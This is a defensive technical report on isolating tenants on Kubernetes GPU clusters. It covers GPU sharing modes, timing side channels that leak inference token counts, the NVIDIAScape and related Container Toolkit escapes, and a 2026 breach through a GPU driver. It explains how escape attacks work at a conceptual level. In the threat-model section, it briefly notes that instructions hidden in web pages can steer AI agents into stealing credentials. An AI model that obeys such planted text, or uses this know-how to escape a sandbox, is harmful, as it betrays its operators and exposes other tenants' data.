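# Security of GPU clusters that run machine-learning workloads on Kubernetes

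## How a GPU reaches a container in Kubernetes, and what tenants share

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. An operator describes what should run, and Kubernetes chooses the machines, starts the programs and restarts them when they fail. Each machine in the cluster, physical or virtual, is called a node. Kubernetes places pods on these nodes. A pod is one or more containers that run on the same node and share a network address. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from the other programs on the machine.

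Organisations that train or serve machine-learning models use Kubernetes to manage graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. GPUs are expensive and a single workload often cannot keep one busy, so several teams or customers tend to share a cluster, a machine or even a single GPU. Each team or customer is a tenant, a party whose workloads run beside those of others it has no reason to trust. The isolation between tenants depends a good deal on how a container gets access to the GPU.

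Running machine-learning workloads on Kubernetes is common. In its annual survey of January 2026, CNCF (2026) found that 82% of container users ran Kubernetes in production, up from 66% in 2023. Of the organisations that host generative AI models, 66% used Kubernetes for some or all of their inference, the work of answering requests with a trained model, while 44% of all respondents did not yet run AI on it. About 98% of the surveyed organisations had already adopted container-based methods, so Kubernetes use among companies at large is probably lower. In March, CNCF (2026) put the number of AI developers who work with such methods at 7.3 million. *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Mike Stefaniak, head of containers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), on AI workloads that start tens of thousands of GPU machines in one cluster.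 Amazon's engineers are trying to scale Kubernetes from its conventional 5,000 nodes towards 100,000.

### From a request to a running pod

A model server is a program, such as vLLM or Triton, that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. To run one, a tenant writes a short specification that lists the container image (the packaged file system from which the container starts), the memory the server needs, and one NVIDIA GPU. The tenant sends the specification to the API server, the component through which people and programs read and change the state of the cluster. The API server stores the specification in a database, but the container has not started yet.

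Next, the scheduler finds the pod, which has no node yet, and picks a node with a free GPU for it. The scheduler's GPU counts come from a device plugin, a small program from the hardware vendor that runs on every GPU node. According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, the plugin first registers with the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on the node, under a resource name, which for NVIDIA's GPUs is "nvidia.com/gpu". It then sends the kubelet a list of its devices and their health. The kubelet passes the count on to the API server, and Kubernetes then treats GPUs as a countable resource that tenants can request only in whole numbers.

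After the scheduler assigns the pod to a node, the kubelet on that node requests a device from the plugin. The plugin returns the device files to add to the container, the directories to mount, the environment variables to set, and device names in a common format called the Container Device Interface. The kubelet passes this list to the container runtime, the software that starts containers (containerd, for example).

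A program uses an NVIDIA GPU through the GPU driver, which has one part in the operating system's kernel and another in ordinary libraries. The versions of the two parts must match, so an image can't just include its own libraries. Instead, as a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host gives it access to the GPU and to the node's copy of the driver libraries. The model server can then start, copy its model into GPU memory and begin to accept requests. The toolkit runs with full privileges on the host, which is risky because it handles containers whose images tenants chose. The security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) through which a malicious image could mount the host's entire file system.

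The device plugin is also a security risk. It needs privileged access to the kubelet's directory, so an attacker who takes it over is close to controlling the node. Kubernetes also leaves cleanup between tenants to the vendor. The original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-3573*, gives clearing GPU memory as an example of a step that a plugin may carry out before it hands over a device. Kubernetes therefore does not guarantee that the next tenant will find empty memory. That depends on the vendor's plugin and driver.

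### Dynamic Resource Allocation

A tenant that requests GPUs by count cannot describe the device precisely or request a fraction of one. Google Cloud names the lack of fractional requests as a main reason for Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a newer method in which a tenant describes the device it needs.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* (DRA) describes how a container gets a device. The vendor's DRA driver publishes a ResourceSlice, which lists a node's devices and their attributes. The administrator or the vendor defines DeviceClasses, categories such as "large GPU for training". The tenant writes a ResourceClaim, which requests a device from a class and can add conditions. The scheduler finds a device that satisfies the claim, reserves it and places the pod on a node that can reach it. The vendor's driver then configures the device as the claim specifies and attaches it to the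 container.

The core of DRA became generally available in Kubernetes 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). According to the current documentation, it is stable from 1.35 and administrators can no longer switch it off. NVIDIA has since moved its DRA driver into the Kubernetes project and dropped the beta label (CNCF, *Understanding dynamic resource allocation in Kubernetes*, 2026). Version 1.38, due on 16 December 2026, should also make divisible devices and fractional capacity stable, according to Vaughan-Nichols.

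DRA lets containers share a device, which the device plugin rules forbid (time-slicing, described below, works around this by inflating the device count). Up to 256 pods can use one DRA claim, but they must all be in the claim's namespace, which in Kubernetes is a named group of objects. Operators commonly give each tenant its own namespace, which keeps sharing by claim within one tenant. The exception is a maintenance mode called admin access, which opens devices that other pods are already using. Only users who can create claims in a specially labelled namespace can invoke it, so permission to set that label in effect gives access to other users' GPUs. The Kubernetes developers warn against giving admin access to regular users of a shared cluster.

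### The host kernel and the GPU driver

Whichever method delivers the GPU, the container runs as an ordinary process on the node. Standard containers on a node all share the host's kernel, and their isolation consists of restrictions that this kernel enforces.

Kernel namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, limit what a process can see by giving it its own process list, network interfaces and file tree. Control groups cap the processor time and memory it can use. Seccomp, a system-call filter, restricts the requests the process can make to the kernel, such as opening a file or starting another process. Container runtimes also withhold many of the root user's special rights by default. Two kernel security modules, AppArmor and SELinux, can limit which files and other resources a program can access.

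These restrictions share a weakness because the host kernel that enforces them is also what they protect. A flaw in a system call that the filter permits can still give an attacker control, as Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* notes. An operator can also remove most of the restrictions by running a container in privileged mode, which overrides the seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux settings and grants every root capability. Even without such mistakes, Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, since a virtual machine has its own kernel. An attack in which code inside a container gains control of the node is called a container escape.

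GPU access weakens the isolation between a container and the host kernel. The container receives device files for the GPU driver, and the model server sends commands to the driver through ioctl, a general-purpose system call for device-specific requests. A system-call filter cannot block ioctl without disabling the GPU. It can check the command number, but it cannot read the memory that holds the command's parameters, and mistakes in handling such parameters are a well-known source of kernel bugs. The tenant can therefore send input directly to a large body of vendor code that runs with full kernel privileges.

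gVisor, a sandbox from Google, shows how awkward this is to police. It puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This kernel handles most system calls itself, so few reach the host kernel. Only the real driver can operate the GPU, however, so a component called nvproxy passes driver commands through. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that NVIDIA can change the format of these commands in any release, so nvproxy needs separate logic for each driver version and accepts only selected commands from selected versions. This exposes less of the driver, but it was not meant to keep GPU tenants apart, and gVisor's design document, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal. Users also lose features in *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's commercial version, which supports only CUDA workloads (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming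 system for GPUs) and may not support RDMA, the fast network transfers between machines' memories that large training jobs rely on.

A GPU can also read and write main memory directly, without involving the CPU in each access. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and main memory, holds a table of the addresses each device may access and blocks all others. This matters most when a virtual machine controls a GPU, because a hostile tenant could otherwise use the GPU to read or write the host's memory. The IOMMU works device by device, so it cannot distinguish between two containers that use one GPU through the same host driver. It also does not protect the GPU's own memory.

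### What each way of sharing divides

A normal request gives a pod exclusive use of a whole GPU. NVIDIA also supports several ways to share a GPU. With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on it at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into up to seven partitions. Two further modes involve virtual machines. A vGPU is a share of a GPU that appears to a virtual machine as its own device, while passthrough gives a virtual machine the whole physical GPU.

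The table shows what tenants still share in each mode. The L2 cache is fast on-chip memory that serves all of a GPU's compute units unless the GPU is partitioned. PCIe connects the GPU to main memory, and NVLink is NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs.

| Mode | What the mode divides | Host kernel and driver | GPU memory and L2 cache | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | The GPUs of a node, by container | Common | Separate chips | PCIe and NVLink common within the node |
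| Time-slicing | Time on the GPU | Common | Common | Common |
| MPS | Nothing by default; the operator can cap compute and memory | Common, with a common MPS service | Common, though each program has its own address space | Common |
| MIG | Compute units, cache, memory and memory channels | Common | Separate partitions | PCIe common |
| vGPU | GPU memory, plus either time or MIG partitions | Own kernel and driver in each virtual machine; hypervisor and NVIDIA's host software common | Memory in fixed shares; cache common unless MIG divides it | Common |
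| Passthrough | The GPUs of a machine, by virtual machine | Own kernel and driver; hypervisor common | Separate chips | PCIe common; NVLink too, unless the operator separates it |

Time-slicing offers the least protection. The administrator sets the device plugin to advertise each GPU as several replicas, for example four, and the scheduler can then place four pods on that GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives the same warning.

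One pod cannot normally read another's data just by naming an address, because each CUDA program runs in its own context, the GPU's equivalent of a process, and contexts keep programs' memory apart. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes this arrangement as the GPU's default. "No memory isolation" means that the hardware is not divided between workloads. They all draw on one pool of memory, and one that takes too much can harm the rest, according to Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing*. Software can ration the pool. For example, NVIDIA's Run:ai scheduler gives each workload a fraction of the memory, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing*. But tenants still share the same cache and memory chips, and a fault in one program can affect another.

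Time-slicing can also divide a GPU unfairly between tenants, because the GPU gives equal time to every process and NVIDIA sets no limit on the number of processes in a pod. If one tenant runs a single process and another runs nine, and all of them are busy, the first tenant gets a tenth of the GPU. In the default configuration, a time-sliced GPU has the same resource name as an exclusive one, and only a node label with the suffix "SHARED" distinguishes them. A tenant who requests one GPU without checking that label can unknowingly share it with other tenants.

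MPS has different weaknesses. Since the Volta generation of 2017, each program under MPS has had its own GPU address space, but the programs run simultaneously, and a fatal fault in one can stop the others. MPS is better suited to cooperating processes from a single user than to processes from unrelated users.

The documentation describes much stronger isolation under MIG, where hardware isolates each partition's memory and faults so that it works like a small separate GPU. Gu and colleagues list what a partition receives: compute units, ports on the chip's internal network, slices of the L2 cache, memory controllers and memory channels. The isolation guarantee does not cover the PCIe bus. The second generation of MIG, introduced with the H100 in 2022, is also part of NVIDIA's plans for confidential computing, where hardware shields a tenant's data even from the machine's operator. Gu and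 colleagues nonetheless found timing effects that cross between partitions in the L2 cache, although MIG divides it.

MIG can also be faster than time-slicing. In a test with speech models on an A100, NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and about 0.76 with time-slicing. Operators still choose time-slicing because it works on older GPUs and allows more than seven tenants. They can also time-slice a single MIG partition. The hardware then still isolates that partition from the others, but the tenants inside it have only the protection that time-slicing provides.

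In the virtual-machine modes, each tenant has its own kernel and loads its own driver, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that driver gains control only of the virtual machine they were already using. To reach another tenant, the attacker must compromise the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, or, with vGPU, the NVIDIA software that runs beside it on the host. Microsoft tells customers of its Kubernetes service to trust only a hypervisor when tenants are hostile, and recommends physically separate clusters for such tenants.

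Tenants on separate nodes still share an API server, and any pod in the cluster can open connections to any other unless a NetworkPolicy restricts which pods may exchange traffic. The Kubernetes developers also caution that an intruder who escapes from a container onto a node may be able to use the kubelet's permissions to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster.

### The attackers and their aims

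How much this sharing matters depends on who the tenants are. Inside one company, they are usually teams that trust each other to a degree, and most of the danger comes from accidents and stolen accounts. A cloud provider that rents out pods cannot assume that trust. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* advises operators to assume that tenants who manage their own part of a cluster run untrusted code.

The simplest attacker is a malicious customer, who can rent a pod and run any code in it, including GPU code, without having to break in. This attacker may want to steal other tenants' model weights (the numbers that training produces, which can cost millions of dollars to compute), their users' prompts, or their training data. Some only want computing time that others pay for.

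An attacker without an account on the cluster can get in through container images and models that tenants download from public collections. Some model files, notably those in Python's pickle format, can run code as they load, and that code has all the rights of the pod that loaded the file. The attacker may use it to steal credentials, because a pod often holds keys to cloud storage and to Kubernetes itself, or to mine cryptocurrency on the tenant's GPUs. If the node has a flaw like the one Wiz found in the Container Toolkit, running a malicious image can be enough to take control of the node.

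Outsiders can also get in through model servers, which parse requests from the internet. A bug in that parsing can let an attacker run code inside the pod, with access to the victim's weights and every prompt that passes through the server. Isolation between tenants then determines whether the breach spreads to other customers.

The newest case is code that an AI agent writes and runs. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and it may write a program and execute it seconds later without anyone reading it first. When such code does harm, the cause is often just a mistake by the model. But instructions hidden in a web page or document can also steer an agent, and whoever planted them usually wants the credentials and data that the agent can reach. In November 2026 CNCF (2026) took OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, into its portfolio of early-stage projects. NVIDIA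 says that an agent with GPU access in OpenShell cannot read host files outside its permitted paths, connect to unauthorised hosts, or gain extra rights through the GPU. File rules and a network proxy support the first two claims, but the third holds only as long as the GPU driver has no exploitable bug.

### Leaks through timing, and the two phases of inference

An attacker can sometimes learn about a victim's work without escaping the container, because programs that share hardware slow each other down and the delays reveal information. A side channel is a leak through timing or another side effect of the victim's work.

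Prime+Probe, which Gu and colleagues describe, is the textbook example of a cache timing attack. The attacker fills part of a cache with its own data. If the victim then uses that part of the cache, the victim's data pushes some of the attacker's out. The attacker reads its own data again and times each read. A slow read means the data had to come from main or GPU memory, so the victim must have used that part of the cache. Kernel namespaces and system-call filters don't help, because the attacker never touches the victim's data or breaks an access rule. Researchers have made the method work on GPUs without MIG. This particular attack fails between MIG partitions, because they share no part of the L2 cache.

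A covert channel relies on the same physical effects as a side channel, but the sender cooperates. Two programs that are not supposed to communicate agree that one will keep a shared component busy to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while the other measures the delays. An attacker could use this to get data out of a pod that has no network access. Researchers also use covert channels to measure leaks, because they control both ends and can count bits and errors. A good covert channel does not prove that a side channel is practical, because a real victim does not deliberately send a clear signal.

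An attacker can infer a language model's activity fairly easily because of how the model produces text. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answer a request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together in a burst of heavy computation and stores intermediate results for later use. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a new pass through its layers for each token because each depends on the one before it.

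Both phases run as a series of CUDA kernels, functions that a program launches on the GPU (the name has nothing to do with the host kernel). Prefill and decode launch them in different patterns, and an attacker who can detect the launches can work out when one phase ends and the other begins. The rest is arithmetic. If prefill takes a time P that grows with the length of the prompt, and each decode step takes a roughly constant time s, then an answer of m tokens takes about

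T ≈ P + m × s.

If a decode step takes 25 milliseconds and the attacker sees decode last five seconds, the answer had about 200 tokens. The attacker can similarly estimate the prompt's length from the duration of prefill. When a server processes many users' requests in one batch, the phases of different requests mix, which should make the pattern harder to read.

Token counts can reveal what kind of task a user has set, since a summary is much shorter than its source and a translation is about the same length. Gu and colleagues also argue that the counts can hint at the topic of a request.

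## NVIDIAScape: root on the host from a container image

In May 2025 researchers at Wiz reported that a malicious image could hijack the NVIDIA Container Toolkit while it prepares a container, and so become root, the administrator account with unlimited rights, on the node. They reported the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack products through flaws unknown to the vendors. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and two days later Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, named after the researchers' nickname for the flaw, gave the technical details.

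NVIDIAScape is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-23266, and NVIDIA rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), gives the components of that score: the attack is simple, requires only an ordinary user's rights, and does not need a victim to click on or approve anything.

### How the image takes over the toolkit

Container runtimes follow a standard written by the Open Container Initiative. The standard lets other software register hooks, which are programs that the runtime launches at fixed points in a container's life. The toolkit does much of its work through hooks because it has to act after the runtime starts building the container but before the tenant's program starts.

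One of these hooks handles CUDA compatibility libraries, which let an image built for a newer CUDA release run on a node with an older driver. It runs at the createContainer stage, after the runtime has given the container its own list of mounted file systems but before switching the container to its own root directory. The hook can therefore still reach the node's files, and it runs as a privileged process on the host.

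Wiz found that a createContainer hook inherits the image's environment variables unless someone has configured it not to. These variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts, such as the folder in which to look for its data. Whoever builds the image chooses them, and they are meant for the program inside the container. (An older type of hook, called prestart, begins with a clean environment.) The toolkit did not prevent its hook from inheriting the variables, so a tenant could choose settings for a root process on the host.

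Most environment variables would have no effect on the hook, but one well-known Linux variable forces a program to load an extra library when it starts. Developers use it to replace or inspect a program's functions while debugging. Code in the extra library runs inside the program, with all of the program's rights. The attacker can simply pack the library into the container image, and the hook can load it from there because it starts with the container's file system as its working directory.

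To carry out the attack, a tenant builds an image that contains a hostile library and sets the variable to point to it. Kubernetes places the pod on a GPU node, where the runtime unpacks the image and launches the toolkit's hook. The hook inherits the variable and loads the library, so the tenant's code runs as root on the node before the container's own program starts.

Wiz's Dockerfile for the image was three lines long. The library in its demonstration only wrote the name of the account it was running under to a file on the host, and that account was root. An attacker could use the same access to read the files and memory of every other container on the node, including other customers' model weights and prompts. Giving each tenant a whole GPU or a MIG partition does not prevent this, because it only separates tenants on the GPU, and the hook runs on the host.

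A few months earlier, Wiz had used similar container-escape flaws to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run AI workloads for others. There is no comparable evidence that anyone has used NVIDIAScape against a live service. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, according to MITRE, but that was one day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence about the months since.

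### The toolkit's other escapes

NVIDIAScape was at least the third serious escape through the toolkit in a year. CVE-2024-0132, which Wiz discovered earlier, let an image mount the host's file system by exploiting a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a gap between checking a path and using it. A privileged program with such a flaw might check that a path leads to a harmless directory inside the container, then mount whatever is at that path. If an attacker replaces the directory with a link to somewhere else between the two steps, the program mounts something it never checked.

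CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that an attacker with access to the host's files could also run code on the host, and Wiz describes the result as a full takeover. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in September 2024 with version 1.16.2 of the toolkit. It also released a new version of the GPU Operator, which installs and updates the driver, the toolkit and the device plugin across a Kubernetes cluster.

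That fix was incomplete, as Wiz disclosed in February 2025 when it published the details of the original flaw (iThome, *容器逃逸*). The remaining hole, CVE-2025-23359, was again a race between a check and a use that gave a malicious image access to the host's files. In April 2025, CISA assessed that a working demonstration of the attack existed (GCVE, *CVE-2025-23359*). This time NVIDIA removed the risky step from the default configuration. From version 1.17.4, the toolkit mounts CUDA compatibility libraries from the container only if the operator asks for it.

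EGI, a federation of research computing centres in Europe, gave its sites until 6 March 2025 to patch the toolkit, apply a mitigation or remove the software. Sites that failed to act risked suspension, according to the notice in CERN's *Address vulnerabilities in nvidia-toolkit and nvidia-gpu-operator*.

Neither of these races affected clusters that attach GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI); the AI vulnerability database AVID records this exception for CVE-2024-0132. An operator could reasonably have switched to CDI to avoid them, but NVIDIAScape affected CDI clusters too. Toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to it only in CDI mode, while versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 were also vulnerable in the older mode. The vulnerable hook handles the same compatibility libraries that NVIDIA had stopped mounting by default in 1.17.4. Judging by the version numbers, NVIDIA seems to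 have extended the hook to the older mode in 1.17.5, perhaps to restore the feature that the security fix had removed.

NVIDIA published another race, CVE-2026-24260, on 1 July 2026, with a severity of 8.5. An attacker could use it to run code and gain extra privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. The flaw scores a little lower than NVIDIAScape partly because the attack is more complex, because the attacker has to make the swap at the right moment. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* names version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators had to patch.

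| Flaw | Disclosed | Weakness | First fixed toolkit | GPU Operator with that toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Race between checking a path and using it | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Same kind of race, left open by the first fix | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | Hook inherits settings from the image | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
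| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Race between a check and a use | 1.19.1 | 26.3.2 |

Researchers may have found more flaws in the toolkit. The *nvidia-container-toolkit* page on huntr, a bug-bounty site where researchers submit flaws for review, lists nine reports from the first five months of 2026, most of them about container escapes or the toolkit's hooks. Five were pending, three were duplicates of other reports, and one researcher had withdrawn theirs. A pending report may well turn out to be wrong, but the titles repeatedly mention the same few possible weaknesses, including links that a hook follows and files that it reads from the image.

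### Which GPU Operator versions NVIDIAScape affects

Published advisories differ on which GPU Operator release fixes the vulnerability. In the official record, NVIDIA lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, gave 25.3.1 as the fixed version in an advisory that repeats NVIDIA's table from July 2025. Wiz, however, lists 25.3.1 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) likewise gives 25.3.2 as the version to install.

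The component lists in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain most of the confusion. Version 25.3.0 installs the vulnerable toolkit 1.17.5, and version 25.3.1 already installs 1.17.8, which is not vulnerable. But NVIDIA announced the security fix only under 25.3.2, which also updated the device plugin and the software that manages MIG partitions. The Go programming language's vulnerability database lists both of those components as affected and gives the versions introduced in 25.3.2 as the fixed ones.

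Release 25.3.0 is the last that installs a vulnerable toolkit by default, and 25.3.2 is the first in which every listed component has its fix. The recommended minimum is therefore 25.3.2 for this flaw, or 26.3.2 to cover the 2026 race as well. A newer Operator does not guarantee a patched toolkit, though, because administrators can set the toolkit's version separately. Wiz suggests doing this on older releases to get the fix without upgrading the whole Operator. The same setting can keep a node on an old toolkit after an upgrade, so the toolkit version on each node is worth checking.

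### What the usual defences do against it

Most container hardening settings apply to the tenant's program, but NVIDIAScape succeeds before that program starts and in a different process.

Running containers as a non-root user, a common recommendation, does not stop this attack, though it helps against many others. The setting determines which account the tenant's program uses, but the hook runs as root on the host regardless of the pod's specification. System-call filters do not help either, because the runtime applies them to the tenant's program and not to the hook or any library the hook loads. A pod could therefore meet the strictest of Kubernetes' standard security profiles and still deliver the attack.

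User namespaces would leave an attacker who exploited the hook with far less access to the node, but NVIDIA does not support them for GPU pods. This kernel feature maps root inside a container to an unprivileged account on the node, and the toolkit needs more privileges than that account has. According to NVIDIA's notes for GPU Operator 26.3.1, the hook runs as the remapped user and cannot read the container's configuration file, so the container fails to start. NVIDIA's workaround is to leave user namespaces off for GPU pods, and it has listed no fix in the three releases since.

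Admission policies act earlier, when someone asks the API server to create a pod. An admission controller can inspect the request and reject it. Kyverno, an open-source policy engine, is widely used to enforce such policies, according to CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026). A typical policy forbids privileged containers or requires a non-root user, and a malicious pod can comply with both. The dangerous variable is inside the image, so it doesn't appear in the pod's specification. A policy would have to retrieve the image's configuration from the registry, the server that stores images, and look for the variable there. That could stop this one attack if the operator knew which variable to ban.

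A policy that accepts images only from approved registries is more useful because it limits who can deliver an image. It suits a company whose teams all build from a shared set of images, but a cloud provider cannot adopt it if its product is the ability to run any image.

Admission rules also need an exception for NVIDIA's software, because the containers that install the driver and the toolkit run in privileged mode and share the host's process list. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* advises restricting access to their namespace to the cluster's administrators. A tenant who could create pods there might be able to gain root on the host without exploiting a flaw in the toolkit.

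Image signing has similar limits. The builder attaches a cryptographic signature to an image, and the cluster runs only images with a valid signature from a trusted signer. This stops an intruder who replaces a good image in a registry with a bad one, as long as the signing key is stored elsewhere. But a malicious customer can sign their own image with a valid signature. Signing also doesn't help if a developer builds on a poisoned public image and signs the result.

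Disabling the hook blocks the attack, and NVIDIA provides a switch for it. Without the hook, an image built for a newer CUDA release may fail on a node with an older driver, but this matters little for a cluster with up-to-date drivers. Disabling the hook is a stopgap for one flaw, however, and the toolkit has other hooks.

Updating the toolkit fully fixes NVIDIAScape, but it does not fix flaws in the GPU driver. Whoever runs the nodes has to install the update. Tenants on a managed service cannot do this themselves, and they often have no way to find out which version the provider uses.

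### Why exposure to the internet is irrelevant

Wiz says internet exposure is not a relevant factor for this flaw, so it makes no sense to patch internet-facing machines first, as security teams with thousands of machines often do. The hostile code is inside the container image, which a node downloads through an outgoing connection to a registry. A node behind a firewall that blocks every incoming connection can therefore still fetch the code and run it.

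An attacker's main task is to get the malicious image to run on a target host. On a public GPU cloud, the attacker can rent a pod. Elsewhere, Wiz suggests, the attacker might trick a developer into running the image, or might already have access to the repository from which a company takes its images. Wiz therefore recommends first patching the hosts that are likely to run untrusted or public images. In many organisations this would mean patching an internal research cluster, where people try out new models every week, before a public-facing server that runs one carefully built image.

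Network restrictions could still make it harder for the attacker to send stolen data out. But they are unreliable if the node itself enforces them, because an attacker with root there may be able to remove them.

### When a container is enough

Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that nobody should rely on them alone to separate tenants. It advises designers to assume that a vulnerability exists and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

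Wiz has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud security, and its post advertises a product that finds vulnerable toolkit installations. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* notes that Wiz is owned by Google, which sells cloud computing with its own sandboxes. But the Kubernetes developers also rate containers as the weaker boundary, and NVIDIA confirmed the flaws, so the argument does not depend on Wiz's word.

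Container software unrelated to GPUs has had similar problems. In November 2025 the maintainers of runC, the low-level program that Docker and containerd usually use to start containers, disclosed three flaws in it. A malicious container could make runC write to sensitive kernel files on the host while it was setting up the container's file systems. These attacks closely resemble the toolkit's races. In both cases, a privileged program prepares a container from material that an attacker controls, and acts on a path that no longer leads to the intended location.

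Attackers also exploit older flaws. In June 2026, four years after CVE-2022-0492 was disclosed, CISA warned that attackers were actively exploiting it. This Linux kernel flaw can lead to a container escape. According to iThome, the security company Kaspersky had earlier reported its use in a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach victims through software the victims trust.

If the toolkit runs inside a tenant's own virtual machine, an attacker can't use NVIDIAScape alone to reach other tenants, because root on that machine gives them little that they did not already have. Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a guest machine read host memory in a live service run by the cloud company Vercel.

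Hardened containers are still a reasonable choice for tenants who trust each other. Running a separate virtual machine for every pod uses more memory, takes more work to administer, and makes GPUs harder to share. Two research teams in one company may already have access to each other's models, so an attacker would gain little by escaping from one team's container into the other's. The company can require signed images from its own registry, patch the toolkit within days of a bulletin, and reserve separate nodes for its most sensitive work so that an attacker who escapes a container elsewhere is not on the same node. The settings that fail against NVIDIAScape are still worth having because they limit what an intruder can do after breaking into a model server.

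Trusting a team does not make its images safe, because an honest team can still run an image that a stranger built. If researchers download public images freely, or let an AI agent choose and start containers for them, the people who built those images are in effect tenants of the cluster too. Hardened containers suit a company that controls what its teams run, but at a provider that accepts images from anyone with a credit card, every unpatched flaw in the toolkit gives one customer a way to reach another.

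## The NHN Cloud breach: an attack through the GPU driver

On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that intruders had entered its data centre in Gwangju and installed malware. The company said they had exploited NVIDIA's GPU driver to get into containers, and it later found the malware on hypervisors too. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the driver is separate from the Container Toolkit, which contains the NVIDIAScape flaw, and NHN Cloud has not connected the breach with any toolkit flaw. A provider that had patched every flaw in the toolkit could therefore still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

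The Gwangju site is South Korea's National AI Data Center. It opened in October 2023 as part of a government programme for the AI industry and runs work for about 200 institutions and companies (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). The centre has 107 petabytes of storage and is for AI research and development by companies, research institutions and universities, according to Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*. Many of these tenants probably keep training data and model weights there.

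### From the first attempt to the company's response

NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on its data-centre infrastructure in the Gwangju region at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to CCTV's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026). The company has not yet established when the intruders succeeded, but they could have had access for as long as a week before the breach became public.

The attack then spread from the containers to the hypervisors, which run the customers' virtual machines. NHN Cloud found from its records that some virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had exchanged traffic with outside systems. It published two IP addresses connected with the attack and asked customers to search their own logs for them.

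According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), a summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, NHN Cloud's first countermeasures were to block the attackers' addresses, disable the programming interface of a management tool they had compromised, isolate the nodes they had used, and revoke access rights the company believed had leaked. It also reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began to notify affected customers individually. Faisal adds that the company opened a centre for compensation claims. NHN Cloud restored access to its programming interface in all regions at 9 a.m. on 7 December, after emergency work on its infrastructure.

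Two days before the announcement, attackers flooded another NHN Cloud region, Pyeongchon, with traffic and disrupted its console. The company has not linked the two incidents.

### What the company has not explained

NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or given a CVE number or driver version, so other operators cannot check whether they have it too. Press accounts of NHN Cloud's notice differ on whether there was one flaw or several. KBY Technologies reports that NHN Cloud applied security patches, but NHN Cloud has not said what they fix, so the patches don't show whether NVIDIA had a fix ready before the attack.

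Several accounts of the breach mention five high-severity driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on 30 September, but there is no evidence that the attackers used any of them. Nexo Causal's *NHN Cloud confirma invasão de hipervisor na Coreia do Sul* (2026) points out that BleepingComputer also mentions the five flaws but doesn't claim that the attackers exploited them.

The company has not explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors either. A driver flaw would normally give them control of the kernel underneath the container, and what they could reach from there depends on how NHN Cloud had set up its machines. If one host kernel ran both the containers and the customers' virtual machines, a single exploit could have been enough. If the containers ran inside a virtual machine, the attackers would have needed a second flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the NVIDIA vGPU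 software that runs alongside it. Alternatively, they could have stolen an administrator's credentials and logged in to a tool that controls the hypervisors.

The compromised management tool and the revoked access rights are most consistent with stolen credentials. But a company may revoke rights as a precaution, and the attackers may have reached the tool only after they controlled a hypervisor. Whether credentials were stolen matters to other operators because a driver patch fixes the flaw that let the attackers in but doesn't protect an administrator's password that can be reached from a GPU node.

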